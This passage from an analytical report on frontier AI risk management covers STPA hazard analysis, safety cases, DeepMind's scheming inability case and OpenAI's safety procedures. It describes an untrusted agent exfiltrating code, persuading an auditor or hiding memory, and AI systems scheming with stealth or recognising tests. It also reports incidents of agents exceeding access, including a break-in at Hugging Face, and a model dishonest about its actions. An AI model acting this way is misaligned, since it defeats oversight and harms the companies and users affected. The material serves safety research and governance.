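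So perplexity would supply the unit in the load-rating table, but not the margin or a rule for what happens at the limit. A company could still use it as an internal alarm, where the data and method stay the same, and Mowshowitz supports publishing it mainly for comparisons within a company. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

### STPA on an AI agent

A threshold indicates when a model may have become dangerous, but developers need hazard analysis to understand how an accident would unfold. Although their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that they describe no systematic method. STPA looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and Mylius tried it on a published scenario.

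In the scenario, an AI company uses an AI agent for research that involves confidential code. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so it has put checks in place. Other models flag suspicious work for a human auditor to inspect, and ordinary software passes tasks along and clears the agent's memory between tasks. The danger is that the agent will send the code to someone outside the company.

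Mylius listed six losses the company would want to avoid and concentrated on the theft of its intellectual property. He took his hazards from a threat model he assumed the company already had, and analyzed one of the 18 it listed, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He then drew a diagram of the company's control structure, including its staff, software and models, and applied STPA's standard questions to each command. Finally, he picked four of the unsafe commands and worked out how each could occur.

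| Unsafe action | One way it could come about |
|---|---|
| Staff shut the agent down too late | They are under pressure to finish the research |
| The memory reset does not work | The software has a bug, and nothing confirms that the reset succeeded |
| The auditor approves malicious work | The agent has persuaded the auditor to trust it |
| The agent keeps information between tasks | The checks overlook storage that the reset does not clear |

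The first row is the best argument for the method. The monitoring has worked, and the security staff know about the attempted theft and have the means to stop it, but they lack the authority to overrule the managers who want results. A team that only tested the monitoring model could not have found this problem, because it comes from how the company assigns authority.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but he did not show that such an analysis had missed them. He took his hazards from the existing threat model, so he identified further ways for known hazards to occur, not new hazards. He compared his results with a safety case sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive. No second team analysed the same system without STPA, and he accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

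Mylius also analysed an imaginary company, and only the period after it had put the agent to work. Infocom, again relaying TechCrunch, describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent got access to a public chatbot service during a training task, and users' images leaked. An analysis with the same scope as Mylius's would have left out that agent because the incident happened during training. The diagram could be widened to include training, but it would take longer to draw and require the developer's help.

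Mylius suggests that a company have one or two people apply STPA to a single threat model and compare the resulting list with its existing one. He cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment was made in hindsight, but the exercise would take little staff time for companies of this size.

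### From a test score to a sum of money

STPA gives no probabilities. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to supply some in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report that describes nine models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. Each divides a type of attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The yearly damage is the product:

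damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The figures below are invented to show the calculation for an ordinary kind of online extortion.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Damage per year | £20 million | £43 million |

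An analyst can base the middle column partly on records of past attacks, although many victims never report them. The right-hand column is mostly expert judgment. The only measurement of the AI model is its score on tests such as Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. Experts then estimate how a model with that score would change each input. They answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues also had language models play the experts. That is cheaper, but if one model plays ten experts, its mistakes are likely to appear in all ten answers.

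Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range for the result. In the invented example, AI makes the damage 2.2 times as large. If each of the three changed inputs could be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.65 to 7, so the analyst could not be sure that AI had increased the damage. If the experts are too optimistic about all three inputs, or too pessimistic about all three, the range is wider still.

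The weakest part of the risk model is the link between test results and actual crime. A competition task has a known solution and nobody defending the target, while a real company may notice the attack and disconnect its computers. Once models solve nearly all the tasks in a test, their scores also no longer show which model is more dangerous.

Barrett and colleagues report that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and extends them to more targets, though the effects vary by attack. Such findings are more believable than any estimate of total risk, as they were in the Reactor Safety Study. In the example, a safeguard that reduced attacks per group from 30 back to 20 would cut the damage by a third, while one that reduced the number of groups back to 100 would cut it by only a sixth. These proportions are the same whether a successful attack costs £200,000 or £2 million.

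### Start rough, or do the modelling first

Some researchers want developers to begin with the accepted risk, as the hoist's designer did. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that developers state how much risk they tolerate, model the paths to harm, and use that model to derive both the thresholds and the required strength of the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) instead recommends basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, and using accepted levels of risk to help set those thresholds.

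Karnofsky argued in 2024 that companies should not wait for practices of that quality, but should publish imperfect ones, use them and improve them, as they do with products. Other industries took decades to develop their standards, and AI developers may not have that long. If nobody may adopt a threshold until a full risk model supports it, developers will release many models with no threshold. Karnofsky has a personal interest in the question, since he later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

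One objection to letting companies revise their own rules is that they can weaken them as well as improve them, and both have happened. California and the EU have built on the voluntary frameworks, and OpenAI now writes about residual risk and safety margins in a legally required document. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and it paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026. But when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

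Competition explains much of this. OpenAI cites what it lost by pausing as a reason for common standards, according to Anews, though Infocom notes that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce them. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks, for reasons unrelated to any incident. A company can improve its measurements alone, but a delay puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals delay too.

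Karnofsky was probably right that frameworks should come before full risk models. The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 gave legislators something to build on, and few would have been written if full risk models had been required. But bridge builders who improved their rules by experience learned from collapses, and nobody wants to learn about AI-assisted weapons from disasters. Developers therefore have to learn more from near misses and rough models. A developer could start by publishing, next to each threshold, its best guess at the yearly probability of severe harm, with a range and the reasons for it. The guess would be poor, but publishing it would still follow Karnofsky's advice.

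## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A developer that has tested its model against a capability threshold and added safeguards still has to explain why the model is safe enough with those safeguards. Oil companies and nuclear operators do this in a safety case. AI researchers began to adapt the method in 2024, and in September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar as a condition for continuing to train its most capable models.

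### How the method reached AI

Two papers from 2024 laid the groundwork. Clymer and colleagues set out ways to argue that a model is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers of frontier models (the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models) should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal covers the companies that make the models but not those that build products on them. A developer would therefore have to write its safety case before anyone knows what all those products will be.

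The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research topic in the same year. According to Feakins and colleagues, AISI researchers built on Clymer's scheme and published templates that developers could adapt to their own models. In one, the developer argues that its model cannot make cyberattacks worse. Another outlines how a company could use an AI agent that it doesn't trust. Mylius took the scenario for his STPA study from this second template. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

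### Three reasons why a model might not cause harm

Most of these cases rely on one of three arguments, which Clymer and colleagues call inability, control and trustworthiness. Each has an equivalent in the example of the hoist, when a worker tries to lift an engine still bolted to its van.

| Argument | Why the hoist's rod survives | Why the model does no harm | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
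| Inability | The motor is too weak to break it | It cannot do the harm, even if it tries | Skilled testers tried hard to bring the ability out and failed |
| Control | The cut-outs stop the motor | Safeguards would stop it | The safeguards withstood attackers at least as capable as the real ones |
| Trustworthiness | The worker lets go of the button | It could do the harm but is not disposed to | The model behaves well even when it has no reason to think anyone is checking |

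The inability argument is the easiest to support. Testers usually can't let a model attempt the harmful act, so they give it an easier substitute task. A model that fails the easier task would presumably fail the real one. This reasoning does not hold if the testers did not bring out everything the model can do, or if the substitute is harder than the real task in some way they overlooked.

It also goes out of date quickly, because developers keep making models more capable. Suppose a model has a quarter of the ability that would make it dangerous, and this ability doubles every four months. Its successors will reach the dangerous level after two doublings, or eight months. If the doubling time is really three months, they will reach it in six, and a company that tests every six months will have no margin left.

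A control argument can still hold for a more capable model, because it requires only that the model be weaker than the safeguards around it. Testers have to assume that the model intends harm. They might tell a model to get around the safeguards, or train one to try, and measure how often it succeeds. This argument will also eventually become harder to support as models improve, and the developer may not notice if the testers are worse than the model at finding ways around the safeguards.

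Trustworthiness is the hardest to establish, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Even thousands of good results support the claim that a model is trustworthy only as far as the tests resemble real use. The claim is much easier to refute, since a few cases of bad behaviour are enough. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

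Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, in which the developer defers to the judgment of AI advisers it has reason to trust. That may become necessary if models grow too complicated for people to assess. But the developer would first need a safety case for the advisers based on one of the other three arguments.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked the ability to cause severe harm by pursuing such aims. It did not try to show that Gemini had no such aims, which would have been a trustworthiness argument.

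*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the argument in two branches. In one, DeepMind claims that a scheming model needs two abilities to cause severe harm. It needs *stealth*, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. It also needs *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as what it is and who oversees it. In the other branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini lacks at least one of these. With H for severe harm, S for enough stealth and A for enough awareness, the argument is

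if H, then S and A

not S, or not A

therefore not H

If both premises are true, Gemini cannot cause severe harm by scheming, so any doubt has to be about the premises. DeepMind supports the premise about what a schemer needs with published research and its own threat analysis, and the premise about Gemini with tests on stand-in tasks.

The argument seems to have some redundancy, since it fails only if DeepMind is wrong about both stealth and awareness. How much this helps depends on how likely the two mistakes are to occur together. For example, the tests might leave a 10% chance that Gemini has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that it has both would be 1% if the two were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. Testers who failed to bring out one ability may well have failed with the other for the same reason. Engineers had the same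 problem with the hoist's two cut-outs.

Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than any other model in their study at telling tests from real use, which also gives some reason to wonder about its situational awareness. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but it would help a scheming model.

### What the reviewers could not find

The six part-time reviewers of DeepMind's case, who reported in April 2026, came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer read the paper alone and noted concerns before the team applied Assurance 2.0.

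They thought DeepMind had been unusually open about the structure of its argument and some of its weak points, and they praised it for publishing the tests. But they could not establish exactly what DeepMind was claiming.

DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm". In other work, the company described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide whether a given harm was severe. The reviewers could not assess a claim on that basis, so they supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 200 people and injured nobody else would be severe by the reviewers' definition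 but not by OpenAI's. The claim "This model cannot cause severe harm" could therefore be true in one company's safety case and false in another's for the same model.

DeepMind's paper also lacks a model of the system being assured, so the reviewers could not tell whether "Gemini" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and other software around it. Similarly, a hoist designer who did not describe the whole hoist might certify its motor without specifying the load.

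DeepMind says the safety case applies to "internal deployment" but doesn't specify which teams would use Gemini, or for what. The reviewers point out that Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. A model that a few researchers use to summarise papers has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that edits those products' code.

They were also unsure which risks were in scope. DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse by people and misbehaviour by models as separate categories, which leaves out cases where the efforts of a criminal and a scheming model combine. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it purely as research.

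The hoist's safety case covers 20 years, but DeepMind does not state and justify a comparable period for Gemini's. A time limit matters more for Gemini because DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. For example, an assistant is more useful if it understands its situation. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observations would invalidate the case.

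Finally, DeepMind published no hazard log or estimate of the residual risk with its paper. It may have such documents internally, but the reviewers had no access to any. They did their own analysis and found ways a model could do damage long before it caused a disaster. For example, staff who rely too much on AI may let safety checks decay, and a later model could exploit the gaps. Using the three ratings from the car standard ISO 26262, the reviewers concluded that the case probably needed a high level of rigour. The harm would be severe, exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and it was uncertain whether people could intervene in time.

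Some of these criticisms are harsh if DeepMind only meant to explore the method, because they apply the standard of a finished safety case for a product to a research paper. But even an exploratory paper would be weaker without definitions, because other researchers need them to check whether the argument works.

### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers' most important objection is that DeepMind relies on an intuitive analogy to support the premise that a scheming model needs exceptional stealth. DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples, case studies or formal threat analysis to support this.

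They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into service that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks and reached a system with a great deal of power, though nobody had hidden anything.

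DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, whereas its argument is about deliberate scheming. But if a well-meaning engineer can crash millions of computers with one mistaken update, a scheming model with the same access would need to get only one change past the same checks. It might have to disguise that change, but this takes much less skill than working against a company unnoticed for months. The model would probably be caught after such an outage and so could not do worse, but the main claim covers even a single severe incident.

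Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. The CrowdStrike loss meets that definition, but it would be far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how severe harm is defined, and DeepMind left that definition out.

DeepMind could repair the argument by keeping Gemini away from any system where one change can do so much damage. This would be sensible, but part of the case would then be a control argument, and DeepMind would need evidence that the restrictions work.

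The premise that a scheming model needs at least basic situational awareness has a similar gap. DeepMind cites two papers for it, but the reviewers read them as showing only that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a basic level is the minimum scheming requires.

### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think most AI safety cases have a deeper fault. The developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing too alarming and argues that it can release the model. Safety engineers start the safety case at the design stage and use it to decide what to build. The researchers compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test how engines cope with bird strikes, for example, but this is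 one step among many.

They also challenge the original justification for AI safety cases. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommend the method because of its record in other industries, but AI developers can no longer appeal to that record if they leave out the practices behind it.

The critique also identifies some smaller faults. In AISI's template for cyberattacks, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards, although the point of a safety case is to let a company argue from its own circumstances. Hilton and colleagues later implied that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for models with limited abilities. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, since a more dangerous model needs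 a more careful organisation around it.

The main criticism, that the literature concentrates on the decision to deploy, fits some papers better than others. Clymer and colleagues do concentrate on that decision. But Buhl and colleagues write of systems that are safe enough "to develop or deploy", and they count design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's paper discusses these steps briefly.

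Their own worked example deals with two dangers: that a model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it is *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. They take existing sketches of AI safety cases as a starting point and add the risk assessment that a safety engineer would expect underneath. (They call both dangers "hazardous events". In Guide 51's terms they are closer to hazards, because somebody still has to ask for the help, or the model has to act.)

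For the danger from weapons, a case on these lines might draw on decisions like the following.

| Stage | What the developer could decide | What it could add to the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Not to build a kind of model whose reasoning staff cannot follow | Evidence that staff could notice a problem |
| First stage of training | To leave dangerous technical material out of the data | A reason to expect the model to know less |
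| Later training | To train the model to refuse such requests | A barrier between the knowledge and the user |
| Before release | To have experts try to get help from it | A check on whether the earlier measures worked |
| In use | To investigate misuse and withdraw the model if necessary | Evidence that the case still holds |

A developer that starts at the fourth row can still produce a test report, but if the model turns out to help the experts, it will be too late to make the easiest fixes.

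AI developers have a partial defence for relying on tests of the finished product more than aircraft makers do. An engineer who makes a rod thicker can calculate how much stronger it will be, but nobody can calculate how much information about nerve agents a model will be able to give after its developer removes certain papers from the training data. The model may be able to reconstruct the information from what remains. Removing the papers still counts as evidence of safety. If experts fail to get help from a model trained without the papers, the tests and the removal each give a reason to believe it is safe, and the two reasons have different weaknesses.

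### Does writing a safety case harm judgment?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the method itself. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people worse at finding out what is true, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. His objection resembles Leveson's argument about confirmation bias.

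Bowen and colleagues criticise safety cases for a related reason. They write that a developer only has to present one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop".

Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms describe badly made safety cases, which engineers call "paper safety". A good safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development, which is what Greenblatt asks for. They also think Bowen and colleagues misread the British military rules they rely on, under which engineers keep reassessing equipment until it goes out of service.

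This is a fair account of what safety engineers recommend, but AI companies may not follow it. The ministry responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had decades of experience with military equipment, yet the safety case was still a paper exercise. A young company racing its competitors is at least as likely to produce one.

Greenblatt's alternative also has a gap. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to release a model, and that person will have some argument in mind for their judgment. Unless they write the argument down, nobody else can check it. The DeepMind case gives some support to both sides. DeepMind relied on a premise that had little evidence, as Greenblatt might have predicted. But because DeepMind had written the premise down, six outsiders working part-time could find the weakness.

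### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

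A news report from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The training team writes a safety case explaining how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone else then looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

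IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into effect. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the recommendations cover reinforcement learning but not a model's use inside the company or its public release.

| Part of a safety case | On the hoist | In OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
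| System and use | Loads of up to 1,000 kg in a dry workshop | Frontier reinforcement learning runs |
| Accepted risk | One death in 100,000 years from each hazard | Apparently left to the senior reviewers |
| Argument and evidence | A claim for each way the load could fall | Training, containment and monitoring |
| Challenge | An electrician who questions the wiring | A written dissent, and a veto for each reviewer |
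| Upkeep | A new test after each change | A plan to pause runs if a new problem could invalidate the case |

The guidelines are strongest in the last two rows. A dissent by someone who did not write the safety case resembles the counter-cases of Assurance 2.0. It also answers part of Greenblatt's objection, because one person now has the job of looking for problems.

The three leaders' vetoes add less protection than three independent checks would, because the leaders work for the same company, read the same document and know what a delay would cost. If each had an even chance of catching a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, only 1 flaw in 8 would get past them. In practice, a flaw that neither the case nor the dissent mentions will probably get past all three.

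The accepted risk is the weakest row. Neither Wallstreetcn's account nor Mowshowitz's list of the guidelines' headings gives a level of risk that would be too high, so a leader who vetoes a run has to persuade colleagues that the remaining risk is excessive without a figure to point to. The list does have a heading on whether the account of residual risk is complete, which corresponds to the row on other ways the load could fall in the hoist's case.

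Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines are a good list to aim for and far better than current practice, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is also uneasy about their reliance on lists. He would count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it, much as engineers study near misses.

The guidelines make real progress in answering the York critique because they require a safety argument while the developer can still change the model. But they still start late, because by the time reinforcement learning begins, the developer has already chosen the model's design and most of the text it learned from.

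### The account of 18 November

Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It presented these changes as part of its response to a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, though "may" doesn't specify how often either will do so. These reviews extend the process beyond the training runs that the September guidelines covered.

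The account also shows that OpenAI relies mostly on containing and monitoring the model during research, because it is less certain of the model's behaviour at that stage. As the model gains wider access, its alignment becomes more important. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, OpenAI's argument moves from control towards trustworthiness. This shift is hard to avoid, since a fully contained model cannot be useful to the public, but it means that OpenAI relies more on the argument with the weakest evidence just when the most people could be harmed.

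OpenAI hopes that several layers of protection will make up for a weakness in any one of them, but a single cause could make several layers fail together (a common-cause failure). For example, a model that was good at recognising tests could make both the evidence for its alignment and the tests of its monitoring unreliable.

### Bringing in outsiders

The main remedy safety engineers offer for a biased safety case is an outside check. On 16 November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. The company says the work will complement its safety cases.

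Mowshowitz reproduces the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is a much larger effort than the review of DeepMind's case. They will test four claims about *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developer:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company
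- if a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it

These claims would make a reasonable start on a safety case. The last one supports the two before it, because finding no subversion in tests and daily use means little if OpenAI would have missed it. But all four could be true of a model that behaves differently once it has more access or a new kind of task. To conclude that a model is safe to release, OpenAI would also need to claim that the tests and internal use resembled how the model will be used after release.

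The other assessments are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and will see some of the safety case documents. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Many safety researchers say this arrangement falls short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's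 parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

OpenAI says the assessors will have what they need. Its list of what they may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes source code, training data and talks with the engineers responsible. OpenAI cannot have Apollo's findings removed merely because they are unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms are better than those given to DeepMind's reviewers, who worked almost entirely from published documents.

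A larger gap is that, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Much of the September procedure consists of such practices: somebody writes a dissent, the training team answers it, and a leader is willing to use a veto. The hoist's safety case likewise assumes that workers test the limit switch at the start of every shift, and an inspector would have to be there when a shift starts to check this.
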